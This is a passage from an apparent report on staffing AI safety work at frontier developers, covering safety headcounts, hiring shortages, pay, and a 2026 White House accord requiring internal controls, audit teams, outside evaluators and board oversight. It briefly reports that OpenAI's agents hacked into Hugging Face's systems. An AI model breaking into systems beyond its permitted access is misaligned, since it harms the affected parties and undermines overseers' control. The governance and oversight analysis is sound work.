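Seniority helps most when the officer wants to stop something and others resist. It does not help if the officer shares the company's optimism, which is the more likely problem with a founder who believes in its mission. In both of its reviews, METR found that Anthropic had been too confident or had understated how fast things were moving. This is consistent with that concern but does not prove it, because an outsider in the role might have accepted the same survey.

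Anthropic does not appear to have published any evidence that the officer has refused or delayed a release, which would support the case for seniority. It did keep one of its most capable models, known only as Model 2, for internal use, but it is unclear what part the officer played in that decision. Mowshowitz suggests that the model may have been too dangerous to release or just too specialised.

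Williams and Freund propose that the board approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. This would leave a senior person in the post and give the final decision to directors, most of whom the Trust can remove. The directors would need their own advisers to read the test results, or they would depend on the officer for nearly all their information.

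## Why these posts are hard to fill

OpenAI's Preparedness team went nearly a year without a single head before the company hired one from Anthropic. Gaps like this have several possible causes. Few people may have the right mix of skills, or experienced managers may be much scarcer than junior researchers. Companies may create too few posts or give them too little authority, and good candidates may leave or never apply. The remedy depends on the cause, since training more candidates won't fill a post that a company has not agreed to fund.

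Much of the research on hiring covers nonprofits and government bodies. These employers pay less than AI developers and need more policy and outreach staff, so the findings may not apply to OpenAI or Google.

### How many people do this work

The best recent estimate for AI companies comes from a Bloomberg column, Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). The labs declined to give Olson staff figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to count safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety out of more than 11,000 employees, or just over 3%, according to the full text in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

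The count could be wrong in either direction. Glass.ai probably missed people whose online profiles say little about their work, but it also included temporary fellows and people in bug bounty programmes, some of whom may not be employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the figures too low but didn't provide their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and safety staff embedded in other teams are usually hard to count. Even if the true number were three times the count, it would be only about a tenth of the workforce.

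The estimate leaves out Meta and Microsoft. Microsoft said in 2023 that it had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, most of them part-time. The estimate therefore covers frontier safety better than responsible AI.

Estimates for the whole field, including nonprofits, are rougher. A contributor to the online discussion *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* put the total at about 400 in 2022 and cited a newer figure of 1,100 full-time equivalents for 2025, including 600 in technical work. In the comments on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a reader objected that the lists included Google DeepMind but not other frontier companies. The author replied that some of the figures were based on guesses about what fraction of an organisation's staff worked on AI safety. Subtracting one estimate from another would therefore not give a reliable count of the people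 working outside companies.

### Rare combinations of skills

If the right mix of skills is rare, employers would be expected to ask for it, pay extra for it and still struggle to find it. There is good evidence that they ask for it, some evidence that they pay extra, and little evidence on how often they fail to find it.

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analysed three years of adverts from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Of these, 645 were for jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and 440 were for jobs at nonprofits.

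| Skill | Developers | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| Most common | Information security, 49% | Research, 47% |
| Second | Software engineering, 39% | Policy, 30% |
| Third | Research, 37% | Outreach, 21% |

A fifth of the developers' adverts called for both information security and software engineering, and 17% called for both research and software engineering. Someone who followed advice based on nonprofits might prepare for the wrong job. However, 80,000 Hours lists only jobs it considers important on the board, and its staff choose the skill labels. No label covers model evaluation, so the data can't measure demand for evaluators.

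Kanthasamy and Jones's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025), an IAPP survey of more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries, gives some evidence that employers pay more for a mix of skills. Median pay for people who worked on both privacy and AI governance was 12% higher than for those who worked only on AI governance, and 38% higher than for those who worked only on privacy. Some of the difference may be due to seniority or country.

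*AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) gives less support to this explanation. It uses an earlier IAPP survey of about 670 people at companies and other organisations, conducted in spring 2024. Only 31% named a shortage of qualified AI professionals as an obstacle (the report's text gives 23.5%), while 49% named a poor understanding of AI and the underlying technologies. Many of these organisations only use AI, so their needs are simpler than a developer's.

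Some skills that AI developers need are rare because people can learn them only on the job. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees distinguished safety research from the work of building its results into a released model. Engineers doing that work have to make the model less harmful without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Nobody outside a frontier company can practise this, so the companies mostly fill these posts with their own engineers.

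Vague job definitions make it harder to tell who is qualified. In September 2026, Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* was still defining the profession's roles and the knowledge each requires. Platform product managers, described earlier, are also hard to assess because employers disagree about which of their skills is essential.

### Too few senior people

Hiring outside the companies roughly fits a shortage of senior staff, which should leave employers with plenty of junior applicants and long searches for managers. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviewed about three years of material on hiring and found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should finish in 2026, about twice the estimated size of the whole field a year earlier. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* found that 46% of open jobs at eight AI safety organisations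 had a senior title and 6% were open to people early in their careers.

The hiring managers MATS interviewed said that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so organisations hire people who need very little of it. They also rely heavily on references from colleagues they trust, because a bad hire would waste supervisors' limited time.

Management skills seem to be in even shorter supply than research skills. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of organisations working on AGI named the people they found hardest to hire, including chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and Europeans who know about AI. In a 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours reported that its own survey and one by a grantmaker both found senior management and operations posts the hardest to fill. Among the 349 leadership adverts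 in Zurek's data, 52% called for management skills and fewer than 9% for research.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, suggested in 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* that research managers are hard to find partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves rather than manage someone else's. He added that a good research manager need not be an excellent researcher, and that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well.

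These sources agree partly because they draw on one another. Zurek warns that the review leans heavily on Kidd and MATS, and 80,000 Hours got its list of overlooked roles from Kidd. The sources also mostly describe nonprofits. A chief of staff with deep knowledge of AI safety is useful to a think tank of 40 people, but that is weak evidence about who should run Microsoft's Sensitive Use reviews.

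Rapid growth is a simpler reason to expect a shortage at developers. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI and Anthropic have five to ten times as many staff as in 2023, so at most a fifth of their current employees can have been there since then. A company can hire experienced managers from elsewhere, but they still have to learn how its models and teams work.

AI tools may be making the shortage worse. Interviewees told MATS that experienced engineers notice when an AI has written badly designed code, while juniors often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. If they are right, companies will want more senior people but give fewer juniors the chance to become senior.

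### Posts that companies do not fund

Some teams have enough work and supervisors to take on more people but no approved vacancy. MATS found that internal headcount limits stopped such teams from growing at some larger, well-established organisations, but it does not say how many organisations or whether any were AI developers.

In the 2024 IAPP survey, only 10 of 671 respondents (1.5%) said their organisation would need no more AI governance staff in the next year, but just 8% said it was recruiting an AI governance professional. Some of the others may have planned to give the work to existing employees. Money was part of the problem, since 64% called their AI governance budget insufficient and only 18% sufficient. Only 6% of organisations with budgets under $100,000 were recruiting, compared with 38% of those with more than $5 million.

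Among respondents who reported a shortage of qualified people, 77% also said their budget was too small. A manager who offers too little pay will get no suitable applicants, and may honestly report a shortage of talent. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask only whether hiring is difficult.

In the survey, about 35% of respondents named weak representation at senior levels as an obstacle, 32% named budgets and 31% named a shortage of qualified people. These shares are too close to rank, so the survey doesn't show whether money or authority is the bigger problem. Nobody seems to have tested whether a post with a veto attracts better candidates than an advisory one, though some of the staff Ali and colleagues interviewed found responsibility without authority hard to bear.

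The evidence on developers is more about their priorities than their budgets. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined open roles in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% of Anthropic's openings and 28% of OpenAI's, compared with 12% and 7% for research of all kinds. Denain and Hutcheson did not count safety jobs separately, and they point out that one advert may lead to ten hires or none, so these shares are not shares of new staff.

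The word "safety" in a job advert can also mislead. According to Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety*, some of the posts OpenAI advertised after the Hugging Face break-in were for people to explain its safety work to the public. Such work may be useful, but the people doing it would not test models or block their release.

European job adverts show a similar pattern to the American figures. 105.5 The Dove's *The AI governance confidence gap* cites a count by Axipro of adverts in eight EU countries, which found 3,004 jobs building AI and 446 governing it, or about seven to one. The ratio was 16 to one in Sweden and 3.5 to one in Ireland, where many American technology firms have their European headquarters. One reviewer can check the work of many engineers, so a ratio of seven to one does not necessarily mean there are too few governance jobs. The figures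 come from material supplied by Vanta, which sells compliance software and has an interest in making the gap look large.

OpenAI went a long time without a head of Preparedness, but for part of that time it had chosen not to put one person in charge, so the gap is weaker evidence than it seems that the post is hard to fill.

### People who leave or stay away

To show that people avoid these jobs for moral reasons, a researcher would need to ask candidates why they turned down offers and compare them with candidates who accepted. No such study of AI developers seems to exist. There are only a handful of public resignations and a long-running argument on the subject.

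Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI and Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic resigned within days of each other in February 2026, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. Hitzig left because she feared that advertising in ChatGPT would push OpenAI to maximise engagement, as she believed Facebook had done. Sharma, who led safeguards research, wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions. Only Sharma held a senior safety post, and neither resignation shows how many colleagues felt the same and stayed.

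Some people object to taking these jobs at all. In a discussion of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, one writer argued that working at Anthropic helps only if its leaders deserve trust, and otherwise adds another competitor to an AI race. One reply is that Anthropic will train models anyway, so it is better if careful people test them. Which side is right depends partly on what the staff have the authority to stop.

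Companies do seem to worry about what their employees think of them. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin says they fear that employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. Wiblin wants more staff to object in public, so he has a motive to believe this threat works.

Pay is easier to measure. In the IAPP's 2025 survey, 71% of respondents said they would change jobs for higher pay and 43% for career progression. The medians below come from that survey. LaLonde's *Privacy Salary Benchmark* shows that the IAPP was still using it for North American benchmarks in November 2026. The ranges come from job adverts, including one by 80,000 Hours (2026) for someone to run its candidate database.

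| Work | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| Privacy only | $123,000 median |
| AI governance only | $151,800 median |
| Privacy and AI governance | $169,700 median |
| Legal and compliance, technology sector | $205,000 median |
| Technical AI governance, technology sector | $221,000 median |
| OpenAI, Program Manager, Safety | $162,000–$240,000 advertised |
| OpenAI, product manager, Safety Measurement | $293,000–$385,000 advertised |
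| 80,000 Hours, Talent Database Lead, London | £112,000–£130,000 advertised |

Low pay is unlikely to keep privacy lawyers or compliance managers from joining a frontier developer. It could still keep machine learning engineers out of these posts, since they can earn as much or more building products at the same company. Nonprofits have a harder time competing on pay. Advisers at 80,000 Hours sometimes describe a nonprofit job as an "impact sabbatical", a few years on a lower salary before returning to the private sector.

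Job insecurity probably discourages people too, though again the best figures come from a neighbouring profession, in this case privacy. The median privacy team shrank from eight people to five in a year, according to ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security staff. IDM's *Budget Cuts Hit Privacy Teams Hard* (2026) reports that half of the more than 1,800 people surveyed expected further budget cuts. Someone thinking of leaving a secure audit job for AI governance could reasonably take these figures, along with Meta's layoffs and OpenAI's dismissals, as a warning.

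### Vacancies, rejections and cuts at the same time

Employers say they struggle to hire, and yet well-qualified applicants say they can't find jobs. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, gave two reasons in a reply to *80,000 Hours says we need more people*. Many applicants have excellent credentials but lack a particular skill or knowledge of the field, and organisations may not have enough managers to take on more staff. Zurek similarly heard that operations jobs at nonprofits attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

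A shortage of supervisors alone can produce this result. Suppose a team has five senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, and it already has 14 juniors. It can hire only one more junior, whether 20 people apply or 2,000. The team may take months to hire a sixth senior researcher, and until it does, it has no room for the three additional juniors that person could supervise.

Poor selection adds to the problem. Even the best assessments predict job performance only moderately well, and a fellowship with thousands of applicants can spend very little time on each. A contributor to *New talent is coming to AI safety* estimates that applicants may together spend thousands of hours applying for a single post. Employers may also be looking in the wrong places, since about half of the people hired in searches run by 80,000 Hours had never been in its database.

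Companies can cut staff and still struggle to fill posts because they cut one kind of work while hiring for another. Meta dismissed programme managers who ran manual reviews, then hired the founders of a security start-up a few months later. Few of those managers could have done the founders' jobs without retraining. In ISACA's survey, 47% of respondents said their technical privacy roles were understaffed and 37% said the same of legal and compliance roles, even as teams shrank. A team also becomes understaffed when a company cuts its budget without reducing its work.

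### Which remedies add people

Retraining is probably the quickest way to bring new people into the field. Leaders who answered the 80,000 Hours survey thought that, for roles outside technical research, someone with one to three years of relevant experience might need only a short course or fellowship in AI safety. Security engineers look like the best candidates because developers advertise for them so often, but Zurek found very few programmes that train people for AI security. Internal auditors already know how to test a control and would mainly have to learn how models fail. Product managers know how to get engineers to use a tool, but may need more help judging whether a safety test is meaningful.

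Companies can also retrain their own staff. In ISACA's survey, 48% of respondents said their privacy teams trained interested colleagues from other departments. Retraining takes a person from another team, but the recruit already knows the company's systems and the people who run them. It works less well for senior nonprofit posts, where employers want years of familiarity with the field. Some nonprofits now promote juniors who understand the organisation's thinking, even if this means accepting several years' less management experience.

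Fellowships add people too, but mostly juniors. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety, though some would have done so anyway and other programmes may do worse. A bigger intake also needs more mentors, who are in the shortest supply. Fellowships would help more if they trained research managers or gave fellows practice with large shared codebases like those AI developers use.

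The employers MATS interviewed disagreed about how long a fellowship should last. Some thought three months was too short to tell whether a person could work alone. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. Short trials suit employers with a vacancy to fill, but fellows who still have a lot to learn gain more from a longer placement.

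When a company hires from a rival, as OpenAI did with Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, it adds nobody to the field. Such moves can spread good methods between companies, and higher pay may eventually attract newcomers. But a developer that hires from the UK AI Security Institute or a nonprofit evaluator weakens an organisation that checks developers' work. The institute placed 215 of the adverts in Zurek's data, so it is already competing for many of the same people.

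Using AI for part of the work lets a team do more without hiring. In ISACA's survey, 13% of privacy professionals used AI for privacy tasks and another 38% planned to within a year. But someone still has to check the software, and that person usually needs experience, so AI does little to ease the shortage of senior staff. It may also leave juniors with fewer ordinary cases to learn from, as at Meta.

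The cheapest way to relieve the shortage may be to hire good managers from outside AI and pair them with researchers who know the subject. Kidd thinks people who have run a team of 30 or more could be valuable at leading AI safety organisations even without much direct experience of AI. A developer could test this by approving a manager's post on one evaluation team and checking whether the team's researchers then supervise more juniors and finish more tests.

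## What governments now ask companies to staff

Six companies have promised the US government that they will fill some of these posts within weeks. On 29 September 2026 their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of about 300 words on how developers should check their own models. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI.) Infosecurity Magazine lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia; Microsoft did not sign.

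Trump called the accord "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no penalties and that no federal agency supervises it. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that cover some of the same jobs and do carry penalties.

### Four layers and their dates

The accord has four layers. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates for them with the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates the White House published.

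| Layer | Work it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keeping them out of other people's systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Checking that the controls work and that colleagues fix faults | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assessing the same controls independently | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
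| Independent board committee | Receiving everyone's reports and making sure that faults are fixed | Meeting by 31 January 2027, as an aim |

Oddly, each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the auditor to test against. An auditor hired early could help write the standards, but would then be testing controls based on its own advice. Stan also notes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and still have no findings to show its directors in January.

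### Which of the jobs are new

The first layer needs evaluators, safeguards engineers and security staff, whom the leading developers already employ. More of their work now involves monitoring a company's own models during training and testing. The signatories promised to prevent their models from hacking into other systems, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. This requires engineers who monitor the company's own computers and can shut down an expensive training run without waiting for permission, because filters on customers' conversations don't prevent such attacks.

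The second layer is probably the biggest change. Members of this team would check whether a filter was on, whether a dangerous-capability test covered the right model, and whether anyone had fixed the last fault. They would not run the filter or write the test themselves. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team already does something similar for Risk Reports, but more than half of the companies that Stelling and colleagues scored gave internal audit no role in their safety frameworks.

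Most of the signatories are familiar with outside evaluation. For a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave an evaluator access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A permanent arrangement also requires company staff to prepare records, arrange interviews and decide what assessors may see. OpenAI has a "frontier assurances lead", Lama Ahmad, who speaks publicly about its outside assessments.

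Two companies already have a board committee that could serve as the fourth layer. OpenAI's committee can halt a release. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Google's AGI Futures Council includes senior managers as well as directors, so it would not obviously count as independent. The accord does not mention any staff to help these directors.

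### What the signatories left undefined

The National Law Review points out that the accord does not define an independent auditor or set qualifications, test methods or reporting rules. Nobody has to publish an audit, and the accord does not specify what the board committee should do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The companies choose their own auditors. They have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which may fill some of these gaps, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

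The accord sets no minimum size for the internal team either. Suppose a developer has 30 controls, and each takes one person two weeks to test. A two-person team would satisfy the accord and could test all of them in about seven months. But major models come out roughly every 110 days, and repeating the tests for each one would take four or five people, with no time left to investigate an incident.

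The team's purpose also became vaguer between September and December. The original text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces, makes the team responsible for making sure the controls work. Under the December statement quoted by CNA, companies will form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". A company could meet that wording by renaming an existing safety team. Some probably will, because the deadline is four weeks after the statement and experienced people are hard to hire.

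Test methods are a harder gap to fill because the science is immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to get results that apply much outside the test setting. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, went further and called outside assessments "pseudoscience", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. That criticism is too strong for the accord's third layer, because an auditor can usually find out whether a monitoring system recorded last month's training runs, even though it is difficult to predict how a model will behave in a new situation.

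### What the companies have announced

Anthropic has gone furthest. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may say publicly that a redaction went too far.

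METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level study a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at that level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money or operations. Anthropic also keeps the METR team's work from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. These rules are sensible answers to questions that the accord leaves open, but they are Anthropic's own and it can change them.

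The four outside assessors that OpenAI named in November have quite different tasks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will help debug models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This work may well make the models safer, but Goodfire would be a poor choice to audit the same training runs afterwards.

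OpenAI keeps more control over access than Anthropic does. In many cases it approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which employees they talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI.) Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried employee cannot use Apollo as a confidential contact. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

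The other four companies have given less detail. When the Associated Press asked what they had done, Google pointed to a post by Pichai about its testing and its work on shared norms, according to KSL. Meta mentioned its updated standards for capable models and its efforts to refine its board's governance. Nvidia did not reply, nor did SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI. None of the four appeared to have named an auditor under the accord by early December.

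### Whether a checking team counts as internal audit

The accord's second layer resembles the internal audit team that Schuett proposed for AI developers in 2023. He argued that dangerous capabilities can appear without anyone noticing, that developers struggle to prevent harm once a model is in use, and that they did not seem to follow normal practice in managing risk. He thought an audit team could find precautions that do not work, give the board a more accurate account of the risk than executives do, and give employees a place to take concerns. He did not think this would be enough by itself, but he saw no reason for AI developers to skip a step that is standard in other large companies.

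Anthropic's eleven-month lapse with its bioweapon filters gives the argument some support. An auditor with little knowledge of machine learning could have found it, given a list of the places where people use the models and a way to check that each had a filter. Such routine checks often get missed when the people responsible for them are also preparing the next launch.

Judging a risk assessment is much harder. An auditor who had spent a career on payroll systems would probably have confirmed only that the staff survey METR criticised took place. A company can add researchers to the audit team or borrow outside specialists, and borrowing is probably the only realistic option for a small team.

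The other weakness is that internal auditors depend on management. They are employees, and they need colleagues' help to get records and explanations. A formal reporting line to the board gives the head auditor little protection if the chief executive sets their pay or can move them to another job. Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary at the US Treasury, told the Associated Press that both internal teams and hired evaluators can face undue pressure. The same applies to internal audit, which is one reason to have outside assessors as well.

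It is unclear whether the accord's team meets the usual standard for internal audit. The board committee is to receive reports from "the internal and external auditors and evaluators", so the signatories seem to have regarded the internal team as auditors. But the team must also see that problems are fixed, and checking on a repair can easily turn into managing it. In the three lines model, a team that helps run a control belongs to the first or second line, and someone else should audit its work.

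Outsiders can learn little from a team's title. They can learn more from who can dismiss its head, whether it chooses what to examine, and whether directors receive its findings before executives edit them. A team that reports to the head of research and repairs the monitoring software it tests is doing useful safety engineering, but the board still lacks an internal auditor.

### What the law already requires

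The EU has the most detailed rules on roles. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show its compliance in another way.

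Companies that follow the safety chapter must assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. The code's examples of who could take on these responsibilities include a board committee, a head of research, a chief risk officer and a chief audit executive. An internal audit function or an equivalent should support the person responsible for assurance. This is much closer to Schuett's proposal than the accord's "internal team" is, although companies could dispute what counts as equivalent.

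The chapter also requires companies to give these people suitable staff, money, information and computing power. It sets no minimum amounts, so a regulator would struggle to prove that a team of eight should have had twelve people. Still, a broken promise of the kind OpenAI's Superalignment team complained about would at least be relevant evidence.

The chapter lists several signs of a good risk culture. Leaders set an example, staff can challenge decisions, and incentives discourage excessive risk-taking. Anonymous surveys show whether staff feel able to raise concerns, and the company reminds them every year of its policy on protecting those who do. The item on incentives matters most to reviewers and product managers, because a company could get good survey scores while still promoting people mainly for launching products.

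California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models, if their annual revenue is above $500 million, to publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe the internal governance that ensures they do. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the law does not require any specific posts, and each company writes the framework it will be judged by. A company therefore takes on more legal risk if it states precisely who can block a release than if it stays vague. This may help explain why OpenAI's framework for such laws gives its Safety Advisory Group a smaller role than the company's older, voluntary framework does.

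The California law is stronger on protecting staff. It bars developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting, with reasonable cause, a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors every quarter. Before the law, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that, of the companies it graded, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

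This protection covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. An employee who discloses too much to an outside evaluator such as METR may therefore have no protection under this law. A sales engineer who notices a danger may not be protected either, because assessing such dangers is not part of the job.

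New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law on published frameworks and internal governance. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, so they will need someone on duty who can recognise an incident and quickly decide whether to report it. The Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York rely on the state's general labour law, which protects any worker who reports a substantial and specific danger to the public.

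Other states are moving toward mandatory checks. Illinois requires safety audits, and California passed laws in autumn 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes provisions on internal risk management and independent evaluation. It is uncertain how long the state rules will last, because Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aims to block state regulation of AI.

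### Self-policing and Robinson's objection

Supporters of self-policing have a fair point that legislatures rarely move as fast as companies can. The six companies agreed dates about nine weeks after signing the accord. Yoshino and Lemos argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026) that companies have usually moved on to the next technology by the time lawmakers respond to the last one. Developers also know their systems better than officials do, and a law that prescribed a particular test could soon require the wrong one.

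Yoshino and Lemos, who sit on Meta's Oversight Board, think an overseer needs secure funding, control over its own membership and the power to make binding decisions. The accord guarantees none of these to an outside auditor. Even METR, which has an office at Anthropic, can publish a warning but cannot stop a release.

David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and left the companies a lot of freedom. He said that model generations were now weeks apart and that he expected very serious safety challenges soon. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, argued in the same report that self-regulation had consistently failed. She noted that the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden at least had specific guidelines on testing and transparency, which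 the accord lacks.

A company that misses the 31 December deadline would suffer some embarrassment. The FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others after the signing. It might be able to act if a company misled consumers about its safety work, but that is an indirect way to enforce a promise to hire an auditor. The companies with the most to hide would also have the most reason to choose a lenient auditor.

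Rapid change in AI is a better argument against writing technical tests into law than against requiring particular jobs. A requirement for an internal auditor whom only the board can dismiss would make as much sense for next year's models as for this year's. The National Law Review similarly argues that the law should set governance arrangements and leave the methods to companies and evaluators. A company could still comply by appointing a weak auditor with two assistants, so a regulator would have to check what the auditor found and whether anyone fixed it.
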